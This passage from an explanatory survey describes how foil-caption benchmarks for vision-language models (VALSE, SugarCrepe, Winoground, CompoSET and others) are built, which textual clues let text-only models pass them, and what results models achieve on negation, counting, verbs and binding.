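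Simple rules work less well for prepositions and verbs, because most replacements sound wrong, so masked language models generate the new words. For a caption about a cat playing with a pocket knife on a table, the program hides "on" and the model SpanBERT generates alternatives of one to three words, such as "underneath". The program accepts only prepositions that occur in other captions. For verbs, it uses the dictionary database WordNet to exclude synonyms and words with a broader or narrower meaning.

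The next filters check grammar and meaning. An automatic grammar score from 0 to 1 removes preposition and plural foils that score below 0.8. A natural language inference model then compares each foil with its original caption. Parcalabescu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the caption "A mother scolds her son":

- If she "encourages" him, the foil contradicts the caption and is suitable.
- If she "camps with" him, the label is neutral. The foil might still be true, so someone has to look at the image.
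- If she "talks to" him, the foil follows from the caption and is unsuitable, because scolding is a way of talking.

For prepositions and plurals, the researchers kept only foils labeled as contradictions. They dropped this filter for verbs after a manual check found that as many as 97.1% of the "entailment" labels were wrong, which meant the filter would have thrown away many good foils.

VALSE also matched word frequencies. Whenever it kept a pair in which one preposition replaced another, it looked for a second pair with the reverse replacement. In the ball and frisbee example, this would leave equal numbers of replacements in each direction and bring the divergence to 0. The final divergence for VALSE's prepositions was 0.11.

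Finally, three people compared each caption and foil with the image, without knowing which was which. They could choose either text, both, neither or "I cannot tell". A pair passed if at least two people chose only the original caption. Of 8,782 pairs, including the FOIL-COCO sample, 87.7% passed.

GPT-2 was close to chance on most parts of VALSE, but it chose the true caption in 75.0% of preposition pairs. Frequency matching makes "up" as common in foils as in true captions, but a foil can still use "up" in an unlikely phrase, as in VALSE's foil about giraffes bending up to drink water. GPT-2 also scored 76.9% on foils that swap the people and things in a caption, such as "A prize unveils people", even though these have a divergence of exactly 0 because caption and foil share the same words.

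### SugarCrepe's rewriting and balancing

Hsieh and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the foils for their own test, SugarCrepe. To replace a noun, ChatGPT listed the nouns in an MS-COCO caption, proposed a substitute for one of them, and wrote the new sentence. The researchers instructed it to describe a different scene in a sentence that was fluent and made logical sense. Similar prompts produced swaps and additions, such as "and a robot toy" in a caption about a teddy bear and a stuffed fish. The researchers left out negation because a blind model could learn to reject any caption with "no" or "not".

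Foils written by ChatGPT often read better than rule-based ones. For a caption about two adult bears play fighting in the water, an older method changed "water" to "soda", while ChatGPT replaced the bears with "a flock of ducks". However, free rewriting can change more than one word, as it did here. In a comparison of 100 replacements, human raters found ChatGPT's version more sensible in 29 cases and the rule-based version in 11, with 60 ties.

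After people had removed foils that were true of their images, the researchers balanced the remaining pairs against Vera and the grammar checker, a step they call *adversarial refinement*. For each pair and each blind model $M$, they calculated the score gap

$$g=M(\text{true caption})-M(\text{foil}).$$

A positive gap means the blind model scores the true caption higher than the foil. Each pair has two gaps, one for plausibility and one for grammar, so it is a point on a plane. The program divides the plane into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and matches each cell with its mirror image, in which both gaps have the opposite sign. It then randomly removes pairs from the fuller cell until both cells hold the same number.

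In this invented set, ten pairs fall into four cells:

| Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Pairs before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Before balancing, choosing the more plausible caption gives the right answer for 7 of the 10 pairs, and choosing the more grammatical one does so for 6. After balancing, each strategy gives the right answer for 3 of 6 pairs.

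The cells need to be small because balancing the signs overall can still leave a clue. Suppose the true caption was usually more plausible when the plausibility gap was large, and the foil was usually more plausible when the gap was small. The signs could balance overall, but a blind model could still do well by choosing the more plausible caption when the gap was large and the less plausible one when it was small. Matching pairs with gaps of similar size prevents this.

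SugarCrepe has 7,512 pairs after balancing. On these, Vera scored about 49% and the grammar checker 50%.

### Retesting models trained on hard negatives

Researchers had reported large improvements from training CLIP on hard negatives. Hsieh and colleagues checked whether these improvements also appeared on SugarCrepe. They fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO, with and without hard negatives, and tested it on rule-based foils and on SugarCrepe. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. In each row, the training hard negatives were of the same kind as the test foils.

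| | Rule-based, without hard negatives | Rule-based, with | Rule-based, people | SugarCrepe, without hard negatives | SugarCrepe, with | SugarCrepe, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 77.1 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 84.8 | 88.3 | 98.7 |
| Swap | 68.8 | 94.5 | 100 | 70.8 | 76.2 | 99.5 |

Training with hard negatives closed more than 95% of the gap between CLIP and people on rule-based replacements, but about 25% on SugarCrepe's replacements. For swaps, it closed 82% of the gap on the rule-based test and 19% on SugarCrepe. The difference was largest for training on negated captions, which raised accuracy on rule-based negations from 61.2% to 99.5% but barely changed the result on SugarCrepe's additions.

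Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to recognise the clues in rule-based foils. This is plausible, especially for negation. But SugarCrepe's foils have fewer clues and also come from a different source than the foils used in training, so part of the improvement could have been lost because the foils were unfamiliar.

### Clues that balancing missed

Adversarial refinement removes only the clues that its two blind models measure. For example, all six foils remaining in the invented set could be longer than their true captions, and a model could then answer correctly every time by choosing the shorter caption. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility and grammar may not cover every clue.

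Udandarao and colleagues found that length was a clue, since longer texts usually have a lower total probability. Without seeing the images, LLaMA 2 gave a higher total probability to the true caption in 92.0% of pairs where the foil had an added object. Averaging over tokens reversed the clue. The true caption had the higher average probability in only 16.3% of these pairs, so always choosing the less predictable caption would be right about 84% of the time.

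Their caption model, trained on web captions and then on MS-COCO, was a stronger blind baseline. The next table compares its accuracy on SugarCrepe with that of a standard CLIP model that was given the images.

| Kind of foil | CLIP | Blind caption model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 71.1% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 72.4% |
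| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 78.8% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 98.1% |
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 99.2% |
| Average | 72.9% | 82.3% |

The additions are nearly useless as a test of vision. Replacements are a better test, partly because they don't change the number of words. CLIP scored well above the blind model on objects, so it must have used the images there. On relations, such as "standing" for "sitting", it scored lower than a model can without seeing the images.

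Training the caption model on MS-COCO raised its score on replaced objects from 58.2% to 71.1%. This suggests that knowing how MS-COCO captions usually read helps a model tell true captions from foils. People wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the foils, so a model can use any difference in style to tell them apart.

Balancing a test against one model may not protect it even against closely related models. The grammar checker used for SugarCrepe scored 52.7% when Udandarao and colleagues ran it on the finished test. Two models from the same family, trained for other tasks, scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a larger language model scored 79.5%. The researchers recommend taking true captions and foils from the same source, using several of each, and asking models to match captions to images and images to captions.

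### Writing both captions with the same program

Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, avoid the difference in source by generating both the caption and the image. Their program combines objects with colours or positions, writes a caption such as "a red cube and a blue sphere", and has an image generator draw it. An object detector checks that the right objects are present, and a vision-language model checks their colours and positions. In a study, people agreed with the automatic checks at least 94% of the time.

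The program then makes a foil by swapping the colours, which gives "a blue cube and a red sphere". The two captions contain exactly the same words, and neither order is more natural, provided the objects have no usual colour. For positions, the program swaps the objects.

A harder version, the Confusion test, also lets objects and colours repeat. With two objects and two colours, there are four ways to fill the object positions and four to fill the colour positions, which makes 16 captions. The researchers count one as true and 15 as foils, including "a red cube and a red sphere". Taken literally, this method would also count "a blue sphere and a red cube" as a foil, although it is true of the image. People scored at least 95% on these items, so their answer choices probably didn't include that caption.

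As a blind baseline, Sbrolli and colleagues asked the language model Gemma 3 to choose a caption without seeing the image. It scored 51.2% on two-object swaps, where chance is 50%, and 6.5% on the two-object Confusion test, where chance is 6.3%.

Models trained on hard negatives again improved mainly on familiar edits. The best of them, TripletCLIP, scored 64.2% on two-object colour swaps with plain backgrounds, compared with 55.2% for the baseline CLIP model. On the Confusion version of the same items, they scored 37.5% and 34.3%, respectively.

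### Training a blind model on the test itself

Gemma's near-chance scores show that it found no clue from its general knowledge, but a blind model might still learn one from the test items. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose checking for this before releasing a test. They split the test's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four parts with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested on every part, then compare the result with the same model's score before training.

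Brown and colleagues applied the method to questions about images and videos rather than to foils. Training raised their blind model's score on multiple-choice questions from 25.5% to 39.1% on VSI-Bench, but only from 24.2% to 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench questions are built from templates, and the model had learned their regularities. Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, mostly from what it already knew.

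The same method would probably expose a clue in Auto-Comp's Confusion test. The true caption never repeats an object or a colour, and only 4 of the 16 captions are free of repetition. A blind model that learned this rule could be right at least 25% of the time by choosing among those four, about four times as often as Gemma.

One of VALSE's counting sets has an even stronger clue of this kind. To penalise models that favour small numbers, Parcalabescu and colleagues gave every true caption a number of at least four and every foil a number from zero to three. GPT-2 scored 45.3% on this set, but a blind model that learned the rule would score 100%. Models trained on hard negatives may have been able to learn such a rule if the same program wrote their training captions, but models not trained on similar items could not have.

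## Which kinds of word vision-language models notice

VALSE, the test set by Parcalabescu and colleagues, has a separate group of foils for each kind of word, plus a sample of FOIL-COCO pairs for object nouns, so researchers can check whether a model that detects a changed noun also detects a changed verb or a missing "no". The table gives an example of each change and the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of two vision-language models and of GPT-2, which was not given the images.

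| What changes | Example | GPT-2, no image | CLIP | ViLBERT 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun | "zebra" becomes "giraffe" | 80.7 | 88.8 | 86.9 |
| Existence | "There are no animals shown" loses "no" | 58.0 | 66.9 | 95.6 |
| Plural | "some flowers" becomes "exactly one flower" | 51.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| Number | "four zebras" becomes "six zebras" | 51.6 | 62.1 | 76.7 |
| Preposition | a knife "on" a table is now "underneath" it | 75.0 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
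| Verb | a man who "shouts" at a woman now "smiles" | 66.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| Who does what | the woman now shouts at the man | 76.9 | 68.6 | 58.9 |
| Answer about a pronoun | "Are they in a zoo?" gets "Yes" instead of "No" | 54.5 | 52.1 | 75.7 |

ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT trained on twelve tasks at once, had the best average score of the five vision-language models tested. All five date from 2019 to 2021, so these scores are out of date. The number row covers VALSE's balanced set, and the pronoun row covers the larger of its two pronoun sets.

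### Why beating 50% is not enough

ViLBERT 12-in-1 scored 67.7% on prepositions, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-2 scored 75.0% on the same pairs by choosing the caption that read more naturally. A vision-language model could reach 67.7% in the same way, without using the photographs. GPT-2's lead was larger on swapped participants. Parcalabescu and colleagues note that models of the time struggled even with foils such as "A ball throws a tennis player".

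This doesn't prove that ViLBERT 12-in-1 ignored the images, because it may have been worse than GPT-2 at judging natural English and used the images to make up part of the difference. Running the same model with and without images would be a better test. Scores also vary between text-only models. On the counting set with large true numbers and small false ones, GPT-2 scored 45.3%, while its predecessor GPT-1 scored 69.5%.

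The existence result is much stronger evidence. GPT-2 scored only 58.0% there, so language alone is unlikely to explain 95.6%.

### The retest on generative models

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) ran VALSE on four generative models released between October 2023 and August 2024, each with 7 billion parameters. In the pairwise version, a model saw the image with both captions and chose one. In the single-caption version, it saw one caption and judged whether it was correct. These are the results in percent for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest and best of the four.

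| What changes | Pairwise accuracy | Single-caption accuracy | True captions accepted | Foils rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun | 98 | 85 | 93 | 77 |
| Existence | 96 | 95 | 91 | 98 |
| Plural | 87 | 72 | 90 | 55 |
| Number | 86 | 73 | 55 | 90 |
| Preposition | 84 | 59 | 93 | 25 |
| Verb | 87 | 73 | 74 | 72 |
| Who does what | 83 | 67 | 73 | 60 |
| Answer about a pronoun | 88 | 85 | 88 | 82 |

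Only questions about existence and the answers about pronouns were nearly as easy with one caption as with two. On prepositions, mPLUG-Owl3 accepted three quarters of the foils. On numbers, it made the opposite mistake and rejected almost half of the true captions. It accepted 74% of true captions with numbers from zero to three, but only 35% of those with larger numbers.

The other three models averaged 79% to 85% on pairs and 50% to 59% on single captions. One of them, BakLLaVA, rejected every caption. The single-caption prompt always listed "incorrect" as option B, so a model that always chose B would do the same.

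Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that models did better on pairs of captions because they could compare the wording. This is plausible for prepositions and swapped participants, where GPT-2 also did well. It doesn't fit plurals or numbers, where GPT-2 was near chance and mPLUG-Owl3 scored 86% or more. A better explanation for plurals and numbers is that a model can choose between two captions without needing a threshold for calling one of them wrong.

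### Measuring how much an answer depends on the text

Accuracy doesn't directly reveal which input a model relied on. Parcalabescu and Frank measured this with a method called MM-SHAP, which hides parts of the input and records how the probability of the model's answer changes. It has four steps:

1. **Dividing the input.** The text already consists of tokens. The program cuts the image into a similar number of patches, usually 36, so that neither input has many more pieces than the other.
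2. **Hiding pieces.** The program hides different combinations of tokens and patches. For each set $S$ of visible pieces, it records $v(S)$, the probability of the answer that the model gave to the full input.
3. **Crediting each piece.** A piece's *Shapley value* is the average change in probability when the program reveals it, taken over every order in which it could reveal the pieces. For piece $j$ out of $p$,

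$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

4. **Adding up.** The program ignores the signs of the values and adds them up separately for text and image. The *text share* is the text total divided by the sum of both totals.

There are $2^p$ possible sets, too many to try, so the program estimates the values from a random sample of $2p+1$ sets. If the answer has several tokens, it calculates the contributions for each token, rescales them to be comparable, and averages them.

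Suppose, as an invented example, that an input has one piece of text and one piece of image. The answer has a probability of 0.5 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the text, 0.6 with only the image, and 0.9 with both. Revealing the text adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. Revealing the image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.15. The text share is therefore 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%.

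On pairs from VALSE, the average text share ranged from 87% for mPLUG-Owl3 to 96% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models rely far more on text than on images. But the image can still affect the choice when the text share is high. mPLUG-Owl3 was almost always right on existence pairs, where the wording gives little away, even though its text share there was 87%. The text includes the question, both captions and the answer options, so hiding parts of it can disrupt the answer whatever the image shows.

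The measure is also a poor indicator of which words a model notices. The text share for mPLUG-Owl3 stayed between 84% and 89% for every kind of word, even though the model's single-caption accuracy differed by 36 percentage points between prepositions and existence.

### Negation

CLIP scored only 66.9% on existence pairs, far behind ViLBERT 12-in-1. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) investigated this weakness with a larger test called NegBench. In one part, a model chooses among four captions that differ in which objects they describe as present or absent, so guessing would score 25%. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was present, but only 3% of the time when it described what was absent.

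A model can score this far below chance by ignoring the word "not". Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one is "This image does not include a dog". If the model ignores "not", the wrong caption matches the photograph better. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that CLIP-type models give affirmative and negated captions very similar vectors.

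Larger models did no better, even with seven times as many parameters. Two models built for medical images had the same problem. Their accuracy on chest X-rays was 15.8 and 33.2 points lower when they had to decide whether a condition was present or absent than when they chose between two named conditions. Further training on millions of artificial captions with negation did help CLIP choose captions and search for images.

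Generative models cope better with simple negation, as mPLUG-Owl3's 95% shows, but they still struggled with harder questions in 2025. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of these models on negated questions and found significant limitations. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose. According to *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026), the questions had two answer options, and the models' performance dropped significantly. VALSE's existence captions are easier because they only state whether one kind of thing is present.

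### Numbers and actions in newer models

*FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, partly on VALSE pairs, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 91% on plurals with examples. Many models exceeded 90% on a combined set of changed verbs and swapped participants, and Idefics3-8B answered all of these correctly with eight examples.

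Counting was much harder. The best models scored 74% to 77%, and most others stayed below 65%. The best scores for spatial relations were 78% to 79%. Both tasks also include questions from other tests, some with more than two options, so the scores aren't directly comparable with VALSE's.

Foils that swap the participants in an action were among the hardest for ViLBERT 12-in-1, yet newer models do better on actions than on counting. They may have become better at recognizing who is doing what in an image. Their much stronger language models may also be detecting the foils from the text alone, since VALSE's action foils often sound odd, whereas changing "four" to "six" usually leaves no clue in the text. Running the same models without images would help separate these explanations.

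Larger commercial models also made mistakes in counting. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.6% on CountBenchQA, a test of counting questions about images, while GPT-4o scored 84.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.5%. Newer models have since replaced these. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that the best vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting systems when the prompt tells them to locate the objects first.

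### Verbs

Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, tested verbs by keeping the sentence fixed and changing the photograph. For example, a sentence about a girl lying on grass is paired with one photograph that matches it and another of a girl sitting on grass. Other mismatched photographs change the subject or object instead of the verb. The dataset, SVO-Probes, covers 421 verbs and has more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs. The photographs come from web searches and can differ in other ways too, so the comparison is less controlled than a one-word edit.

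The main model in the study, which closely resembles ViLBERT, judged one pair at a time. It accepted 94% of matching pairs, and rejected 52% of pairs with a mismatched object, 40% with a mismatched subject and 28% with a mismatched verb. In a 2022 article about the study, the researchers explain that a verb requires a model to recognise objects and how they relate to each other.

Verbs remained the hardest whether the combination of subject, verb and object was rare or common in the training captions, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. Similarity doesn't explain it either, because the replacement verbs were no closer in meaning to the originals than the replacement objects were.

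Training data made a larger difference. The original model was trained on captions collected automatically from the web, which often don't quite match their images. A version trained on the smaller but more accurate MS-COCO captions rejected 56% of verb mismatches, twice as many as the original. But much of this apparent improvement came from a greater tendency to reject pairs, whether or not they matched. The new version accepted only 75% of matching pairs, and its overall average, which weights matches and mismatches equally, rose only from 64.3% to 68.0%.

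A model that fails this test may still have learned something about verbs. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) hid the verb in a caption and had four older models fill it in. The models predicted the correct verb in more than 75% of captions. But with the whole image hidden too, their top five predictions still included the verb about 60% of the time. The surrounding words therefore account for much of the success.

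### Training on many kinds of foil

*HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more varied foils would help by training models on about 16 million captions, half of them false. A program wrote the captions from *scene graphs*, which list the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. It made the false captions by changing attributes, relations, numbers and statements about existence, among other things. The main models tested date from 2019 and 2020, so the results show the effect of the training data but not what current models can do.

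The table gives the single-caption accuracy of one of them, VisualBERT, on VALSE. It compares training on HNC with training on FOIL-COCO, where only nouns change.

| What changes in the test | Before | After FOIL-COCO | After HNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun | 43.7% | 79.0% | 54.8% |
| Existence | 46.9% | 49.3% | 63.1% |
| Plural | 49.5% | 50.3% | 52.8% |
| Number, zero to three | 49.6% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
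| Preposition | 49.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Verb | 47.8% | 50.3% | 54.3% |
| Who does what | 47.9% | 51.5% | 57.6% |
| Answer about a pronoun | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Training on noun foils did little to improve accuracy except on noun foils from the same dataset. Training on HNC helped with more kinds of foil, and not only because HNC is larger. Training on a sample of HNC the same size as FOIL-COCO's training set raised accuracy to 58.9% on existence and 58.3% on swapped participants.

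Even so, the gains were modest and depended on what the training captions covered. HNC has no captions designed to teach plurals or pronouns, and accuracy on these barely changed. HNC does cover spatial relations, and VisualBERT improved from 47% to 66% on relation captions that people wrote to HNC's templates, but it gained less than two points on VALSE's prepositions. Some of what the model learned was probably specific to HNC's wording. Clues in the text may also have contributed, since a language model trained on the captions alone classified about 58% of them correctly, even under the strictest rules for choosing replacements.

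### Why some words have less effect than others

One explanation is that certain words rarely matter in training captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched several sets of training text for words about position, number and negation, then checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions used those words to describe the image.

| Training text | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation |
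|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, web captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| MS-COCO, captions by annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Training data for the model Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Kamath and colleagues attribute the difference to how people ordinarily communicate. Someone describing a photograph of a cat and a dog has no reason to add that there are no parrots, and rarely needs to say which animal is on the left.

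Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, and in SVO-Probes verbs remained hard when the combinations were common. The choice of wrong captions in training also matters. Dönmez and colleagues point out that in standard training these usually belong to unrelated images. A model can reject most of them by checking the nouns, so training does little to teach it the difference between "on" and "under".

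Models may also fail because they don't extract enough detail from the image. This can't explain CLIP's failure on negation, because checking that a cat is absent takes the same visual information as checking that one is present. It also seems an unlikely explanation for plurals, on which CLIP scored 56.2%. Phi-3.5-Vision, a generative model that uses a CLIP image encoder, was among the models that did well on plurals in FewMMBench, so the encoder evidently captures some of the relevant information, even if CLIP's comparison of two vectors fails to use it. Weak vision is a more plausible cause for larger numbers, where a model has to tell many similar objects apart. But larger numbers are also rarer in captions, which could explain why mPLUG-Owl3 rejected so many true ones.

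Models may also answer from language habits, choosing words that usually go together instead of words that match the image. GPT-2's results and the experiment with hidden verbs show how well a model can do this way on verbs, prepositions and swapped participants. But this doesn't explain why mPLUG-Owl3 accepted 75% of preposition foils. GPT-2 usually rated these foils less natural than the true captions, so a model guided by plausibility should have rejected more of them. The changed preposition seems to have had little effect on the answer, which better fits the explanation based on training captions.

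That explanation also has the most direct experimental support, since changing the captions changes the results. Kamath and colleagues found that simply making the training data or the model larger did not produce these skills. For the same MS-COCO photographs, caption writers made two to three times as many statements about number and position when given the instructions from newer datasets as they did with the original instructions. Kamath and colleagues also wrote instructions that led people to use negation, and training on captions collected this way improved the models.

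## Pairs in which the image changes along with the word

Most of the tests described so far keep one image and change the caption. The foil is then always the false caption, so a model can pass by recognising how foils usually read. A fixed image also leaves out the reverse task of choosing the image that fits a caption, which image search depends on. A search system that gives pictures of a red tin and a blue tin nearly the same vector may return the wrong one.

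Adding a second image that makes the foil true helps with both problems. Each caption is now right for one image and wrong for the other. A blind model that picks the more natural caption will pick it for both images and get one of them wrong.

### Two images and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design with 400 items. Each item has two captions that contain the same words in a different order. One item pairs "the tree is in the shopping cart" with "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four experts wrote the captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching images.

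A model scores all four combinations of image and caption. Let $s(c,i)$ be its score for caption $c$ with image $i$, and let $c_1$ belong with $i_1$ and $c_2$ with $i_2$. An item can pass in three ways:

- **Image-to-text:** each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption, so $s(c_1,i_1)>s(c_2,i_1)$ and $s(c_2,i_2)>s(c_1,i_2)$.
- **Text-to-image:** each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image, so $s(c_1,i_1)>s(c_1,i_2)$ and $s(c_2,i_2)>s(c_2,i_1)$.
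- **Group:** the item passes in both directions.

The model's score on each measure is the share of items it passes. Thrush and colleagues call the image-to-text result the "text score" and the text-to-image result the "image score", but *Why is Winoground Hard* (2022) swaps the two names.

The chance level for passing in one direction is 1/4. A model that gives the four combinations random scores has to win two comparisons, each with probability 1/2, and these are independent because they involve different scores.

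The chance of passing in both directions is 1/6 (16.7%) rather than 1/16, because both directions use the same four scores. An item passes the group test exactly when both matching scores are higher than both mismatched scores. There are six equally likely ways to choose which two of the four scores rank highest, and only one of them passes.

The table gives Winoground results in percent. The figures for SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer dual encoder, come from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), and the GPT-4.1 figure comes from *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

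| | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VinVL, best group score in 2022 | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.8 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

The people saw one image and one caption at a time and decided whether the two matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and its score was the share who said it matched.

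Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below chance. Most scored zero on items whose two images came from the same photo series, with the same people and similar lighting. In the other items, the two images usually show scenes that differ in far more than the captions describe, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of the word order or something else in the photographs.

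### Generating paired images

It is rarely possible to find two photographs that differ in only one detail, so later researchers generated them. Le and colleagues made COCO-Counterfactuals, the source of the remote and toy captions, in four steps:

1. **Replacing a noun.** A program hides each noun of an MS-COCO caption in turn. RoBERTa, a masked language model, proposes its ten most probable replacements, and the program keeps only those that are nouns.
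2. **Filtering the captions.** A second model measures how similar each new caption is to the original. The program keeps captions with a similarity between 0.8 and 0.91, to get a different subject that is still related to the original one. From these it chooses the caption with the lowest perplexity according to GPT-2.
3. **Generating the images.** The image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture for each caption. Left alone, it might also change the child's face, clothes and surroundings. A method called Prompt-to-Prompt limits this by sharing attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture, between the two images. Some edits need less sharing than others, so the program makes 100 pairs of images with varying amounts.
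4. **Selecting a pair.** The program discards pairs in which either image has a CLIP similarity below 0.2 with its caption. It then chooses the pair whose images differ in the way that most closely corresponds to the difference between the captions.

CLIP measures this correspondence as *directional similarity*. If $T_o$ and $T_c$ are the vectors of the original and edited captions, and $I_o$ and $I_c$ those of their images, it is

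$$\frac{(T_c-T_o)\cdot(I_c-I_o)}{\lVert T_c-T_o\rVert\,\lVert I_c-I_o\rVert}.$$

The program started with 25,014 captions and produced 17,410 pairs.

Annotators then saw each image with both captions and chose the better one. They picked the intended caption for 73.2% of images and the other caption for 13.3%. For 10.5% they said that neither caption fitted, and for 3.1% that both did. They correctly matched 67.3% of images for edited captions, compared with 79.1% of images for original ones. Le and colleagues suggest that shared attention sometimes keeps a required detail out of the second image.

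A model can earn the group score for a pair only if both images are right. The two percentages imply that both are right in between 46% and 67% of the pairs. The remaining third to half would count against a model even if it understood both captions.

### Retrieval and training with generated pairs

Le and colleagues used the images to test *retrieval*, in which a model searches a collection for the caption that belongs to an image, or for the image that belongs to a caption. BridgeTower, a vision-language model, ranked the right caption first for 21.7% of images, which was 51% lower in relative terms than its result on the original MS-COCO data. Another model, FLAVA, dropped by 57%. On the images that people had matched correctly, the drops were 41% for BridgeTower and 47% for FLAVA. When FLAVA searched for images instead of captions, it dropped much less, by 16% on all the data and 3% on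 the images that people had matched correctly.

These drops don't isolate the effect of changing one word. COCO-Counterfactuals has 34,820 generated images, while the original data has at most 5,000 photographs, with several captions each on average. If the models searched each collection in full, both the number of candidates and their similarity changed.

Training on the generated pairs had small effects. Le and colleagues trained CLIP on 13,928 real pairs, then repeated the training with half of them replaced by counterfactuals. Average retrieval on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, was almost identical (89.06% and 89.05%). Average accuracy on six image-classification datasets rose from 78.9% to 79.5%. Retrieval improved more on counterfactuals held back from training, by an average of 24% in relative terms across the models tested.

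In *RePair*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with other kinds of training data under the same conditions. Adding 145,000 samples in the style of COCO-Counterfactuals changed the share of searches that ranked the right result first by less than half a percentage point. On ARO, a test of how models combine words, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.6% for attributes and from 51.6% to 48.7% for relations, while both word-order scores rose by one to two points.

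Their own method takes a wrong image or caption that CLIP ranked near the top for a query, edits it just enough to fit the query, and trains on both versions. With only 107,000 samples, this raised the rate at which the correct match ranked first by about two points. The gain disappeared when the researchers chose the starting examples without regard to CLIP's mistakes. Edits seem to help training mainly when they involve a difference the model currently gets wrong.

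### Changing one detail of a scene

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used newer generators to make more tightly controlled pairs. They created 80 scenes and edited each in about 22 ways, which gave 1,776 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scene descriptions, proposed the edits and wrote the captions. A Google image generator drew each base image, then changed one detail to make the foil image. One of the researchers checked every candidate and rejected 22.4%.

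On average, 8% of pixels differ between the two images, compared with about 97% in Winoground. An object detector also found more objects per image, an average of 21 compared with 5 in Winoground.

Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and all of them had group scores below 16.7%. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%, and a standard CLIP model scored 4.4%. The same SigLIP 2 model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an older test with a generated image for each foil caption. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier tests came from differences between the images that were unrelated to the tested change.

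This may explain part of the gap, but the kind of edit matters too. The same model scored only 15.2% on Winoground, where the two images in a pair differ in nearly every pixel. Winoground contains only swap edits, which are hard for dual encoders even when the images are this different.

The average over all of CompoSET also hides large differences between edits. These are group scores in percent for three of the encoders:

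| What changes | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object's colour | 20.4 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| Two objects exchange colours | 2.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| One object's material | 1.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Two objects exchange materials | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| An action | 7.9 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| An object's identity | 5.9 | 29.7 | 8.3 |
| The number of objects | 1.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Whether an object is present | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
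| One object's position | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Two objects exchange positions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

SigLIP 2 and DreamLIP clearly detect many colour changes, and SigLIP 2 also detects many action changes. The near-zero scores for presence are consistent with CLIP's tendency to ignore negation, since the foil captions use "no" to mark the missing object.

### Replaced and swapped colours

Comparing replace edits with swap edits tests *binding*, which means connecting each property with the right object. Suppose the base image shows a red tin and a blue bottle. If the tin turns green, an encoder can match each caption to its image just by detecting green. If the tin and the bottle exchange colours, both images contain red and blue and both captions mention them, so the encoder has to detect which object is red.

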